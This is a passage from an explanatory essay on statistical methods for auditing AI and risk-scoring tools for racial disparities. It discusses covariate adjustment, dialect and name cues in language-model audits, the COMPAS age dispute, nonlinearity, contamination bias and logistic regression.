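Every regression that includes cued race also includes the guess. The researchers set cued race, and its coefficient in a regression without the guess would have given the total racial gap across all the cues. When both are included, the coefficient on cued race leaves out whatever part of the cue's effect is associated with the guess.

The published detection rates allow a rough estimate of the total gap in LLaMA's healthcare advice. They imply that the model guessed "Black" for about 6.5% of Black-cued prompts and 1% of white-cued ones. Multiplying this difference by 0.081 gives about 0.004. Adding the second regression's coefficient on cued race, 0.002, gives a total of about 0.007, or 0.7 percentage points. The published coefficient is therefore only about a third of the gap.

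Tonneau and colleagues conclude from these regressions that the models' behavior follows their own guesses more closely than the cued race. That may be true, but a larger coefficient on the guess is weak evidence for it. If a cue changed the advice only by changing the model's guess, the coefficient on cued race would be zero even though the cue caused the whole difference. The researchers also acknowledge that the guess comes from a separate request, so it may not match anything the model inferred while giving advice.

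Even the total gap would be a poor measure of the effect of dialect, because so few prompts use it. Each request has one version in dialect, 600 with names and 400 with conversation histories. Dialect makes up 0.1% of the 4.55 million healthcare prompts, while names and histories make up 98%. A pooled coefficient is essentially an average over names and histories, for which the racial gaps were usually small.

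Statistical significance is also a poor guide because there are so many prompts. The full results mark the coefficient on cued race as significant in all nine regressions, including one of 0.0003 for OLMo2's healthcare advice. The paper's summary marks none of these nine coefficients as significant, and it omits OLMo2's healthcare coefficient on the guess.

### When the same coefficient changes from +$427 to −$11,057

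The researchers also ran the regressions on the dialect prompts alone. In LLaMA's salary advice, the coefficient on a "Black" guess was −$11,057, compared with +$427 in the pooled regression. For GPT-5.2 it was +$6,214, compared with +$1,239.

These figures measure different things. The pooled regression has a separate variable for each request, so it compares versions of the same request. Each request has only one version in dialect, so the dialect regression had to drop those variables and compare different requests. The salary requests cover 100 job profiles in 66 cities. If LLaMA guessed "Black" more often for people in lower-paid jobs or cheaper cities, the −$11,057 would partly reflect typical pay in those jobs or cities.

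Job and city are features of the original request, so they cannot bias the coefficient on a balanced cue, but they can bias the coefficient on the model's guess because the model may have used them to make it.

The readability coefficients also changed. In LLaMA's legal advice, each extra grade of reading level lowered the probability of a yes by 0.023 in the pooled data but raised it by 0.043 among dialect prompts. Most of the pooled variation in reading level came from the text the researchers put before the request. Among dialect prompts, the variation came from differences between the requests themselves, such as the user's legal problem.

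As a further check, the researchers added more features of the finished prompt to the pooled regressions, including its length, sentiment and politeness. The coefficient on the guess rose from $339 to $1,310 in OLMo2's salary advice and fell from 0.041 to 0.004 in LLaMA's legal advice. They argue that their main finding holds with these controls. But the cue affects these features, and controlling for each one changes which prompts the regression compares.

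### Is readability a mediator, a nuisance or part of the dialect?

When the demographic cue is a conversation history, readability is mostly a nuisance variable. Adding a history raises the prompt's reading grade by about five whether the earlier user was Black or white, because the prompt now includes a chatbot's long answers. This increase doesn't reflect race, so an auditor has good reason to remove its effect, but a regression is a clumsy way to do so. Comparing Black users' histories with white users' histories removes most of the difference in readability, since both kinds of prompt are long. Comparing names with each other does the same, because the line added to the prompt is almost identical for every user.

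Readability can also be a mediator. Rewriting a request in dialect lowers its reading grade by about 0.7, and the model may respond to the simpler sentences. Users who write in dialect get the resulting advice whatever the reason for it, so an audit of the advice they receive should not control for readability. Doing so could at best show how much of the gap readability doesn't explain.

Readability is also arguably part of the dialect itself, because a dialect consists of grammar, vocabulary and sentence structure, and the formula measures some of the same features. Holding readability constant would then remove part of what the auditor meant to test. With enough linguistic covariates, the covariates could perfectly predict which requests were in dialect, and the regression could not estimate a separate coefficient for dialect. Tonneau and colleagues add that readability formulas were designed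 for standard English and may understate how complex other varieties are.

This last view fits dialect best, because African American Vernacular English can't be separated from its grammar. OLMo2's results support this view, since the model never predicted from dialect that a user was Black, yet its largest racial gaps came from dialect prompts. An auditor looking for a response to race itself would find nothing to control for, but users of the dialect would still get different advice.

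Readability is not an allowable covariate here, because a lower reading grade does not make a gap in salary advice fair. The requests already state the job, the city, and the user's education and experience, and the wording of the question should not change the salary advice. Readability might be allowable for a tool that screens applicants for an editing job, though the employer would still have to show that the readability formula measures the skill the job requires.

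The researchers recommend that auditors test several realistic cues and report the result for each, along with the range, instead of pooling them. They also suggest measuring what else each cue changes before drawing conclusions about race. Both suggestions are sensible, as long as auditors use the measurements to describe the cues and don't automatically add them as controls.

### When only the name changes

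Vohra and Ravikiran avoided most of these problems by using only names. They made 40,726 requests and planned 36 comparisons across the demographic groups, settings and formats. None was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. In hiring, the tools rated Black names 0.047 points higher on a 5-point scale and shortlisted them 0.2 percentage points less often. The overall shortlisting rate was 56%.

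A null result is convincing only if the audit could have detected a gap. To check this, the researchers added gaps of known size to the patient rankings for medical triage.

| Planted gap (rank positions) | Estimated gap | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.12 to 0.17 |
| 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.07 to 0.22 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.14 to 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.33 to 0.62 |

The audit clearly detected the two larger gaps but could not distinguish the smaller ones from zero. The published gap that prompted the study was 0.067 positions, small enough for the audit to miss. The researchers therefore collected more hiring rankings and ruled out a penalty for Black names larger than 0.052 positions in hiring, but they could not rule out a penalty of 0.067 in lending or triage.

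The models ranked whichever application came first 0.11 positions higher, an effect at least as large as any demographic gap in the rankings. But each race appeared in each position equally often, so this effect could not bias the racial comparison. Including position as a covariate only made the estimates more precise.

This null result is compatible with the reversals that Tonneau and colleagues found, because names also produced little or no average racial gap in most of their audits. The null result does not show how the same models would treat applicants who write in dialect. Other audits with different cues or models have found small advantages for minority applicants. In *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2025) found that models slightly favored women and non-white candidates across several variations of the experiment. In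 *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025) studied a different task, in which models play people from various groups, and found that names led to less stereotyping than explicit labels did.

### What else a name signals

Names suggest social class as well as race, so changing only the name can change both. Researchers have long recognized this problem in experiments with human employers. If a tool marks down applicants with certain names because it associates those names with poverty, the audit will report a racial gap.

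Besides class, names can also signal age or religious community. In one list used by Tonneau and colleagues, the Black women's names include Bessie, Minnie and Mattie, which suggest an older person. In another, the white names include Yitzchok and Rivky, which suggest an Orthodox Jewish family. The white surnames in the audit by Bone and colleagues include Stoltzfus, Yoder and Hershberger, which are common among the Amish.

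Bone and colleagues argue that class is unlikely to explain their results because they used about 500 names for each combination of race and gender. But the 500 names combine only 19 first names with 26 surnames. More names would average out the quirks of individual names, but would not remove an association, such as one with class, that most of the names share. Vohra and Ravikiran left out each of their 40 names in turn, and no result moved by more than 0.02. This shows that no single name accounts for their results, but it does not rule out a shared association.

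An auditor could rate each name for the social class it suggests and add the rating as a covariate. Like readability, the rating varies with the cue and not with the request, so adding it can change the coefficient. Whether to add it depends on the question. The gap that a real applicant named Lakisha faces includes the effects of what her name suggests about both race and class, so an auditor measuring that gap would leave the rating out. To learn whether the tool responds to race apart from class, the auditor needs Black and white names that suggest the same class. If the lists contain few such names, the adjusted estimate relies on extrapolation.

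A better solution is to state the other attribute in the prompt and vary it independently. For example, a model that knows only a user's race might guess the user's politics and adapt its answer. *Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) tested political questions with 2,700 short user biographies that combined race, gender, age and education with a stated political ideology. Stated ideology shifted the answers far more than race did. Because the two varied independently, neither one's coefficient includes the other's effect.

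A hiring audit could do the same for class by, for example, mentioning a parent's occupation in a cover letter. The racial coefficient would then describe applicants who disclose their class background, and the gap could be larger for the many who don't.

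## What if the output does not follow the covariates in a straight line?

Most of the examples so far gave a beginner and a veteran the same number of points for an extra year of experience, but real tools are rarely that regular. A screening tool might give a lot of credit for the first two years and almost none for the twentieth, or it might penalize group B applicants only when they are inexperienced. The partial regression theorem holds in both cases, but the demographic coefficient can show a disparity that doesn't exist or miss one that does.

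### A group-blind tool that looks biased

Suppose a tool ignores group membership and scores applicants by squaring their years of experience.

| Group | Years of experience | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 |
| A | 2 | 4 |
| A | 4 | 16 |
| B | 1 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 4 |
| B | 3 | 9 |

Group A averages 6.67 points and group B averages 4.67, so the raw gap is −2. Both groups average two years of experience, so controlling for years leaves the gap at −2. The two applicants with two years of experience, one from each group, both scored 4, yet an auditor would probably report that group B scores 2 points lower than group A at the same level of experience.

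The false gap comes from the spread of experience. Group A includes both a beginner and a four-year veteran, and squaring the years helps the veteran's score more than it hurts the beginner's. If the auditor adds years squared as a second covariate, the regression fits all six scores exactly and the demographic coefficient is 0.

The coefficient can even have the wrong sign. If the tool gave every group B applicant an extra point, the group B coefficient would be −1 in the regression with only years as a covariate, even though the tool would favor group B at every level of experience.

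The formula for the coefficient shows when this can happen. Write h(x) for the score a group-blind tool gives someone with x years of experience, and r for the residual from predicting group from x. The demographic coefficient is then

b = Σ r h(x) / Σ r².

This is zero if h is a straight line, because Σr and Σrx are both zero. It is also zero if the residuals average zero at every value of x, which happens when the fraction of applicants in group B follows a straight line in x. Both conditions fail in the example, where that fraction goes 0, 1, ½, 1, 0 as experience rises from zero to four years, while the fitted line predicts ½ throughout.

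The shape of the tool's response to experience can bias the coefficient in a records audit, but not in a balanced cue experiment, which always meets the second condition.

### A penalty that the regression attributes to experience

Curvature can also hide a disparity. In the earlier eight-applicant example of the theorem, only B1 had two years of experience, and B1 had no weight in the adjusted gap. Suppose the tool takes 10 points off group B applicants with less than three years of experience, so B1 scores 42 instead of 52.

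| | Original scores | B1 marked down |
|---|---|---|
| Raw gap | −6 | −8.5 |
| Adjusted gap | −2 | −2 |
| Points per year of experience | 2 | 3.25 |
| Part of the gap attributed to experience | −4 | −6.5 |

The raw gap grows by 2.5 points, and the regression attributes all of the increase to experience. The lower score steepens the line relating score to experience. Because group B has less experience, the steeper line accounts for more of the gap. An auditor would conclude that the tool gives experience more weight than it first seemed to, and that the disparity among similar applicants is still 2 points.

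The regression's errors are a hint that something is wrong. It predicts 47 for B1, which is 5 points too high, and misses four of the other scores by 2.5 points each. But a regression on real data always has some errors, so an auditor could easily overlook these.

We cannot tell from the eight rows whether B1 lost points for belonging to group B, because nobody in group A has two years of experience. A tool that took 10 points off every applicant with less than three years of experience, regardless of group, would produce the same data.

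### Whose gap does the coefficient describe?

The gap often varies with the covariates. Here are 200 invented applicants assessed by a tool that treats junior applicants from both groups alike but penalizes senior applicants from group B.

| | Group A | Group B | Gap in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junior applicants | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Senior applicants | 90 | 10 | −10 |

A regression with a 0-or-1 variable for seniority uses the weights described earlier, which the economist Joshua Angrist published in 1998. These weights favor levels where the groups are evenly mixed. They are 100 × ½ × ½ = 25 for junior applicants and 100 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 9 for senior ones, so the coefficient is −10 × 9/34 ≈ −2.6. In 2016, Aronow and Samii extended Angrist's result to covariates that are not simple categories, assuming that group membership depends on them linearly.

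An auditor could also average the gap over a population chosen in advance. The average is −5 across all 200 applicants, −1.7 across group B, most of whose members are junior, and −6.4 across group A.

Słoczyński (2018), in *Interpreting OLS Estimands When Treatment Effects Are Heterogeneous*, proved that the coefficient is always a weighted average of two such gaps, one for each group's members:

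b = w × (gap averaged over group B) + (1 − w) × (gap averaged over group A).

The weight depends on ρ, the fraction of people in group B, and on how much the predicted group variable varies within each group. Writing V for that variance,

w = (1 − ρ) V_A / [ρ V_B + (1 − ρ) V_A].

In the example ρ is 0.3 and w is 0.79, so the smaller group's average gets most of the weight. If the two variances are equal, w is 1 − ρ, which Słoczyński offers as a rule of thumb. Like Yule's theorem, this result is algebra and needs no causal assumptions. But the two average gaps come from straight lines fitted within each group, so they can be wrong too if the true relations are curved.

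The difference between the two averages can be large. Słoczyński reanalyzed a study of a US job-training program in which participants made up 1.1% of the sample. The regression estimated that the program raised annual earnings by $794. When Słoczyński let the slopes differ between participants and everyone else, the estimated effect was $796 for people like the participants but −$4,930 averaged over the whole sample. The regression put 99.96% of the weight on the participants' average.

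In *Who Is the Regression About?*, Farahat (2026) used a language model to find remote jobs among 35,618 LinkedIn postings and studied how much more they paid. When remote jobs are 13% of the postings, their average gets 81% of the weight.

This may suit an auditor who wants to know how a tool treats members of a small minority, because the coefficient will be close to the average gap for people like them. But if the disadvantaged group is the majority, the coefficient mostly reflects the gap for people whose covariates resemble those of the smaller, favored group.

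### When one group's penalty shows up in another's coefficient

Audits often compare several groups with a reference group in a single regression. Suppose a tool gives junior applicants 60 points and senior applicants 70, except for senior applicants from group C, who get only 58. The tool treats groups A and B the same.

| | Group A | Group B | Group C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of junior applicants | 20 | 60 | 60 |
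| Number of senior applicants | 60 | 20 | 60 |
| Junior score | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Senior score | 70 | 70 | 58 |

A regression on group and seniority gives −3 for group B and −7.5 for group C. The −3 is false because the regression underestimates the effect of seniority. Senior applicants from group C score badly, which lowers the estimate from 10 points to 4. Group A has many more senior applicants than group B, so part of group A's advantage from seniority looks like a penalty for belonging to group B.

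Goldsmith-Pinkham, Hull and Kolesár (2024), in *Contamination Bias in Linear Regressions*, call this contamination bias. It can occur even when the regression has a separate variable for every combination of covariate values, which would be enough to prevent it if there were only two groups. It arises because someone in group C cannot also be in group B, whatever their seniority, and a regression that adds up the effects of group and seniority does not capture this. The weights on other groups' gaps sum to zero, so the bias disappears if those gaps are the same at every seniority level. If the tool took 6 points off everyone in group C, the coefficient for group B would be 0.

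They checked six published experiments and three published studies that compared outcomes across several racial groups. Two of the three racial comparisons had substantial contamination bias. None of the experiments did, because the chance of being in each treatment group varied much less with the covariates. This suggests that cue experiments with several racial groups are also unlikely to have substantial contamination bias, provided that the cues are balanced across requests.

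The simplest remedy is to compare each group with the reference group separately, leaving everyone else out. In the example, this gives 0 for group B and −8 for group C. But the two figures average over different mixes of junior and senior applicants, so an auditor can't subtract one from the other to compare B with C. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues therefore also propose a method that uses the same weights for every group, and they provide free software for both methods.

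### How COMPAS depends on age

The best-known dispute over curvature concerns COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending. ProPublica reported that Black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to get a higher general score, and 77% more likely to get a higher score for *violent* reoffending. The 77% figure comes from a logistic regression on 4,020 defendants that counted medium and high scores as higher (Larson, Mattu and colleagues, 2016, *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*). The covariates were age, sex, number of prior offenses, whether the charge was a misdemeanor, and whether the defendant committed a violent crime in the next two years.

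The 77% figure applies to one kind of defendant, a man aged 25 to 45 with no prior offenses and a felony charge who did not violently reoffend. Under the published coefficients, his chance of a higher score is 9.6% if he is white and 17.0% if he is Black.

Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, argued that ProPublica had misjudged how the COMPAS score depends on age. The formula is proprietary, so they tried to work out part of it from the data. According to the tool's guide for practitioners, the violent recidivism score falls in a straight line with age and with age at first arrest, and rises with measures such as the defendant's history of violence. At each age, people with no criminal history before their current arrest should therefore have the lowest scores. If the guide were right, those lowest scores would form a straight line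 when plotted against age.

They form a curve instead. Rudin and colleagues approximated the curve for the violent score with four line segments.

| Age | Change in raw score per year of age |
|---|---|
| Up to about 22 | −0.205 |
| About 22 to 35 | −0.070 |
| About 35 to 48 | −0.040 |
| Over about 48 | −0.026 |

ProPublica's regression also avoided assuming a straight line, by putting defendants into three age bands: under 25, 25 to 45, and over 45. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018) wrote in their preprint that ProPublica had used a linear term for age, but corrected this in the published version. ProPublica's model still treats everyone under 25 as the same age, although on the estimated curve the raw score falls by about 1.0 point between ages 18 and 25, almost as much as over the next 20 years. If Black defendants in that band are younger than white ones, the race coefficient therefore includes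 some of the effect of age.

Rudin and colleagues then subtracted the age curve from the scores and tried to predict what was left from criminal history, with and without race. Including race made little difference to accuracy. They concluded that COMPAS depends on race at most weakly once age and criminal history are taken into account, and that ProPublica's coefficient may therefore come from a poor model of age.

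### Objections to the reply

Rudin and colleagues make a strong case about age but a weaker one about race. The race coefficient in Larson and colleagues' model could have come from a badly modeled covariate, and Rudin and colleagues are right that an accurate model that includes race doesn't prove that COMPAS depends on race. But for the same reason, they can't rule out that dependence by showing that a model without race is accurate.

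Small differences in accuracy can also conceal a sizable gap. In their linear model for the violent score, adding race lowered the typical prediction error from 0.472 to 0.464. The algebra of the partial regression theorem turns this into a rough estimate of the gap. Adding a variable to a regression lowers the average squared error by b² times the average squared residual of that variable, which is at most 0.25 for a 0-or-1 variable. If race was a single variable of this kind, and the errors come from the same data as the fit, the size of the race coefficient was at least

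√[(0.472² − 0.464²) / 0.25] ≈ 0.17

points of raw score. Between the ages of 22 and 35, that is equivalent to about two and a half years of age. The calculation does not show which group had the higher scores, but a gap of that size would matter to a defendant near a cutoff.

*Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2020) quotes and answers other objections from Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS. Northpointe said that Rudin, Wang and Coker had mistaken an informal description of the formula for a technical one. They replied that the guide prints an equation, and that the company's answer suggests the real formula does transform age, which supports their main finding.

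Northpointe also objected that the researchers had kept age at first arrest in the models they used to test whether any effect of age remained. In addition, the researchers had counted charges, while COMPAS counts arrests, and one arrest can lead to several charges. When they repeated part of the analysis with arrests, the general score showed a somewhat clearer relation to criminal history. Their original finding that COMPAS depends only weakly on criminal history may therefore be partly due to how they measured that history.

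A more serious problem is that neither side had all of COMPAS's inputs. COMPAS uses 12 questions about work and education, including how hard it is to find a job that pays above minimum wage, and the public data contain none of the answers. Rudin and colleagues themselves suspect that the answers are closely related to race. If they raise Black defendants' scores, a racial gap would remain among people of the same age and criminal record even if the model fit the age curve perfectly. Whether that gap is unfair depends on whether difficulty finding work is an allowable covariate.

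The obvious next step is to add the curved age term to ProPublica's regression and see how far the race coefficient falls. Rudin and colleagues mention this step but consider it secondary, because they think nobody should have to guess the formula of a tool that helps decide who goes to jail.

### Controlling for what happened afterward

ProPublica's regression also controlled for whether the defendant later reoffended, which could not have been an input to COMPAS. The reporters wanted to account for the higher rate of recorded reoffending among Black defendants. But people with the same outcome may have posed different risks when COMPAS scored them, as with the borrowers whose lender used a single cutoff.

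Suppose a tool gives a high score to everyone with a 60% chance of reoffending and a low score to everyone with a 20% chance, whatever their group. In group B, 60% of people are high-risk, compared with 40% in group A. The raw gap in high scores is 20 percentage points, and controlling for risk would reduce it to zero. Controlling for actual reoffending leaves most of the gap. Among people who did not reoffend, 43% of group B and 25% of group A had high scores. Among those who did, 82% of group B and 67% of group A had high scores.

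The first pair is close to the figures ProPublica published for the general score, where 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants who did not reoffend had higher scores. A tool that treats equally risky people alike could therefore produce figures similar to ProPublica's, but this doesn't prove that COMPAS treats them alike.

The score may also affect the outcome. Broward County uses COMPAS mainly to decide whom to release before trial, and a defendant in jail has little chance to commit a new crime. Larson and colleagues accounted for this in the violent-score analysis by excluding time behind bars from the two-year period. But detention could also change what people do after their release, for example if they lose their jobs. Later reoffending would then be partly a result of the tool's output, and holding that reoffending constant could hide some of the disparity or create a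 false one.

### Allowing for curves and different slopes

Auditors can allow for a curved relationship by adding squared terms or by using a spline, a series of joined line segments like the one Rudin and colleagues used for age. Either method works only if it can come close to the true relationship between the covariate and the output. Wide bands such as ProPublica's are a poor choice for a covariate whose effect changes quickly within a band.

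Using a separate 0-or-1 variable for each value of a covariate lets the model fit any shape, but leaves less data for estimating the gap. In the years-squared example, this approach gives the correct gap of 0, but only the two applicants with two years of experience contribute to that result. More flexible models also give the auditor more choices, and it is best to make them before seeing the tool's outputs.

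If the gap itself varies, the auditor can add interactions between group and the covariates, but then has to say whose experience the gap refers to. For the eight applicants with B1 marked down, the lines are

group A: score = 50 + 2 × years

group B: score = 35.5 + 4.5 × years.

Averaged over group B's members, the gap is −4.5. This figure finally includes the 10 points taken from B1, which add 2.5 points to the group's average penalty across its four members. But averaged over group A's members, the gap is +0.5, which would mean the tool slightly favors group B. B1's low score has tilted group B's line so much that it predicts a score of 71.5 for a group B applicant with eight years of experience. The data include no such applicant, and at four and six years, where the groups can be compared directly, group B scores 2 points lower.

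The −4.5 also relies on extrapolation, since it assumes that a group A applicant with two years would score 54. Still, reporting both averages would alert readers that the single coefficient of −2 leaves out information about the disparity. Farahat recommends reporting the average for each group, the regression coefficient and the weights that connect them.

### Checking for overlap

Extrapolation is necessary when the groups do not overlap, meaning some covariate values occur in only one of them. With one covariate, an auditor can see this in a table. With many, auditors usually estimate each person's probability of belonging to group B from the covariates and look for probabilities near 0 or 1. People with such probabilities have few or no counterparts in the other group.

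Problems with overlap are common. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues found them in six of the nine studies they examined. When they restricted one of the studies of racial disparities to cases with adequate overlap, the sample fell from 4,037 to 620.

The auditor can restrict the data in this way and say so, but the result then describes fewer people and may leave out those who were harmed most. B1, the only applicant who suffered the extra penalty, would be the first one removed.

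An auditor with access to an AI tool can do better by creating the missing counterpart. Resubmitting B1's application with only the group cue changed would show whether the tool deducts 10 points from everyone with so little experience or only from those in group B. That part of the records audit then becomes a cue experiment, with the usual limits on what a cue can represent.

### Partialling out with machine learning

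If there are too many covariates to choose a curve for each by hand, the auditor can use a machine-learning model to fit the curves. Double machine learning, which the economist Victor Chernozhukov and colleagues introduced in 2018, follows Yule's two-step calculation but replaces the linear regressions on the covariates with more flexible models.

1. Split the data into several parts.
2. Using all but one part, train one model to predict group membership from the covariates and another to predict the tool's output from them.
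3. In the part left out, subtract both predictions from the actual values to get two sets of residuals.
4. Repeat until every part has been left out once, then regress the output residuals on the group residuals.

The splitting is necessary because a flexible model can memorize the people it was trained on, which would let it predict their groups almost perfectly and leave residuals close to zero. It can predict the groups of new people only from patterns that generalize.

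With linear regressions, an auditor can use the output itself instead of its residuals and get the same coefficient. Here both sets of residuals matter, because the remaining error in the estimate depends roughly on the product of the two models' errors. Two fairly good models can therefore give a very good estimate. In the years-squared example, it would be enough for one of the models to learn the correct curve.

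The method does not solve the problem of unequal gaps. Like ordinary regression, its standard form gives most weight to people whose group is hard to predict. Even a perfect model would leave B1 out, because everyone with two years of experience belongs to group B, so the residual would be zero. The adjusted gap would again be −2. Other versions can average the gap over a population the auditor chooses, but they need members of both groups throughout that population.

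Different learning methods and random splits can also give different answers, so auditors should report results from several of each. Because the method handles hundreds of covariates easily, auditors may be tempted to include them all, even those that hide a disparity, as Duke Power's diploma requirement did.

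## What if the output is a yes or no?

A straight line is an awkward fit for a yes-or-no output because a probability can't go below 0 or above 1. If each year of experience added 10 percentage points to the chance of approval, an applicant at 95% would reach 105% after one more year. Auditors therefore often use logistic regression, which fits a straight line to the log-odds of a yes instead of its probability. This keeps every predicted probability between 0 and 1. However, the demographic coefficient can change even when the auditor adds a covariate that is unrelated to group.

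### Odds, log-odds and logistic regression

An approval rate of 80% means odds of 0.8/0.2 = 4, the chance of a yes divided by the chance of a no. A rate of 50% means odds of 1, and a rate of 20% means odds of 0.25. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds: 1.39, 0 and −1.39 for these three rates. They can take any value, so a straight line never runs out of room:

log-odds of approval = a + b × group + c × covariate.

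The demographic coefficient b is now the difference in log-odds between the groups at the same covariate value. Raising e (about 2.718) to the power b gives the odds ratio, which is group B's odds divided by group A's. If a tool approves 80% of group A and 50% of group B, the odds of approval are 4 for group A and 1 for group B, so the odds ratio is 0.25 and b is −1.39.

Odds ratios are useful when the output is rare. Suppose a fraud detector flags one customer in a thousand, and the auditor studies every flagged customer but only 1% of the others. This multiplies the odds of a flag by 100 in both groups, so the odds ratio stays the same, but the gap in percentage points changes. Ding shows that this kind of sampling also leaves the coefficients of a logistic regression unchanged, except for the constant a.

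### An odds ratio that moves without confounding

Suppose a lender's tool reviews applications from two groups, and exactly half the applicants in each group have savings.

| | Approved in group A | Approved in group B | Gap (points) | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With savings | 80% | 50% | −30 | 0.25 |
| Without savings | 50% | 20% | −30 | 0.25 |
| All applicants | 65% | 35% | −30 | 0.29 |

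A linear regression gives a gap of −30 points with or without savings as a covariate, because savings are unrelated to group. In a logistic regression, adding savings changes the odds ratio from 0.29 to 0.25. Statisticians call this property of the odds ratio non-collapsibility.

It arises because log-odds are a curved function of probability. Group A's log-odds are 1.39 with savings and 0 without, which average 0.69, but its overall approval rate of 65% has log-odds of only 0.62. Group B's figures are the same with minus signs. Pooling the applicants therefore narrows the gap between the groups in log-odds but not in approval rates.

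Both odds ratios are correct. The 0.25 compares applicants with the same savings status, and the 0.29 compares the groups as a whole. The 0.29 can't be any kind of average of the odds ratios for the two halves, because both are 0.25. The difference can be larger, as in a medical example from *Planning a method for covariate adjustment in individually-randomised trials* (2021), where the odds ratio is 9 in each half of the patients and 5.4 overall.

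*Rothman diagrams* (2023) notes that students often learn to detect confounding by checking whether an estimate changes after adjustment. With odds ratios, this check can indicate confounding where there is none.

In balanced cue experiments too, adding features of the request can change the demographic coefficient in a logistic regression, though it can't in a linear one. Williams and Jorgensen (2023), in *Comparing logit & probit coefficients between nested models*, made up 500 cases with two unrelated yes-or-no variables that both strongly affect the outcome. Adding the second variable raised the first one's coefficient from 2.17 to 4.50, and its odds ratio from about 9 to 90. In a linear regression, the difference was 48 percentage points with or without the second variable.

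The standard error of the logistic coefficient also rose, from 0.21 to 0.60, whereas adding a good covariate to a balanced linear regression lowers the standard error. *Prognostic Covariate Adjustment for Logistic Regression in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2024) points out that a test for a difference can still become more powerful. This is possible because the coefficient grows too.

### Why the theorem does not carry over directly

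The partial regression theorem is about least squares, and software fits a logistic regression by repeating a least-squares calculation. In Ding's account, each round has four steps:

1. Use the current coefficients to predict each person's probability of a yes, p.
2. Give each person a weight of p(1 − p), which is largest at 50%.
3. Give each person a working outcome, equal to their predicted log-odds plus (y − p) / [p(1 − p)], where y is 1 for a yes and 0 for a no.
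4. Run a weighted linear regression of the working outcomes on group and the covariates to get new coefficients.

The rounds stop when the coefficients settle. A weighted version of the theorem holds for the last regression, so the demographic coefficient comes from the part of the group variable that the covariates don't predict. But the weights and working outcomes depend on p, and p depends on every covariate in the model.

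For example, adding savings to the model raises the final working outcome of an approved group A applicant with savings from 2.16 to 2.64 and lowers the applicant's weight from 0.23 to 0.16. The short-and-long identity doesn't apply here because it requires the same outcome in both regressions.

Another way to see the problem is to imagine that the tool computes a hidden score and approves everyone above a cutoff. Yes-or-no data don't show the score's unit, so logistic regression sets the unit by fixing the variance of the unexplained part at π²/3, about 3.29. When a new covariate explains some of the variation, the model still fixes the remaining variance at 3.29. The unit therefore shrinks and the coefficients grow, in addition to any change from the covariate's relation to group. If the tool actually computes a score and the auditor can get it, a linear regression on the score avoids the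 problem.

The change of scale can hide a covariate's effect on the gap. Williams and Jorgensen also analyzed 1,372 voters in the 2008 US presidential election. With nonwhite voters as group A and white voters as group B, the logistic coefficient for voting for Barack Obama was −2.32. Adding age, income, and feelings about George W. Bush and feminists shrank it by only 8%, to −2.13. In a linear regression on the same data, adding the same covariates shrank the gap by 39%, from −44 to −27 percentage points.

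Williams and Jorgensen guess that most published papers are not badly distorted, and they found only modest errors in the one they reanalyzed. Audits of language models may be more vulnerable to distortion, because the request often determines most of the decision and a regression that includes the request's features can fit very closely.

### Linear probability models

The simplest alternative is a linear probability model, which is an ordinary linear regression on the zeros and ones. The demographic coefficient is then a gap in percentage points, and the theorem and the short-and-long identity both hold exactly.

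A linear model can predict probabilities below 0 or above 1. Its errors also vary more for people with predicted probabilities near 50% than for people near 0 or 1, so the auditor needs robust standard errors. A more serious risk is that fitting a straight line to a curved relation can produce a false gap between groups. A balanced experiment avoids this risk, so the linear model is a good default for such experiments.

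Gillani and Baig (2026), in *Whose doctor does the AI recommend?*, used this method for their main analysis of seven language models that repeatedly chose one of five made-up doctors. Doctors with female names were 2.5 percentage points more likely to be chosen than those with male names, and Black, Hispanic and South Asian names had an advantage of between 1.3 and 2.9 points over white ones. They used a type of logistic regression as a check, particularly for interactions. In a linear model, the gap may appear to depend on a covariate even when the odds ratio is constant. If the lender's tool approved 95% of group A's savers, an odds ratio of 0.25 would mean approving 83% of group B's, a gap of only 12 points.

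### Average differences in predicted probability

An auditor can also fit a logistic regression and convert the result to percentage points. The auditor uses the fitted model to predict each person's probability of a yes twice, once with the group variable set to A and once with it set to B, with the covariates unchanged. The average difference is the adjusted gap, which statisticians call an average marginal effect. In the lending example it is −30 points with or without savings, and in the election data it goes from −44 to −25 points.

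The auditor still has to choose whose covariates to average over and to watch for extrapolation. The logistic curve also shrinks the estimated gaps near 0% and 100%, whether or not the tool's actual gaps shrink there.

*Generating the Modal Worker* (Van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) also converts log-odds into percentage points when reporting overall shifts in representation. The paper uses logistic regressions to compare 1.5 million AI-written worker profiles with US employment statistics.

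Percentage points also make a null result easier to judge. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) found no detectable difference in opioid decisions, but it used only six cases, so the intervals still included gaps of about 20 points.

### The Karlson-Holm-Breen method

Some auditors want to measure, in log-odds, how much of the gap is associated with the covariates. *Comparing Regression Coefficients Between Same-sample Nested Models Using Logit and Probit* (Karlson, Holm and Breen, 2012) proposed a way to compare the models with and without the covariates on the same scale. The method partials group out of the covariates, which is the reverse of Yule's theorem, where the covariates are partialled out of the group variable.

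The auditor first runs a linear regression of the covariate on group, which splits it into x = m + n × group + u. Here n is the group gap in the covariate and u is the residual. The full model is the usual logistic regression on group and x. The reduced model replaces x with u. Substituting for x in the full model shows how they are related:

a + b × group + c × x = (a + c m) + (b + c n) × group + c × u.

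The two models make identical predictions, so they have the same scale. The coefficient on group in the reduced model is therefore b + cn, and the short-and-long identity holds again. In the lending example, savings have no group gap, so n is 0 and the coefficient is −1.39 in both models.

In the election data, the change of scale moved the original coefficient from −2.32 to −3.51 (the reduced coefficient), and accounting for the covariates moved it back to −2.13 (the full coefficient). The two changes nearly canceled out, so the ordinary comparison found a drop of only 8%.

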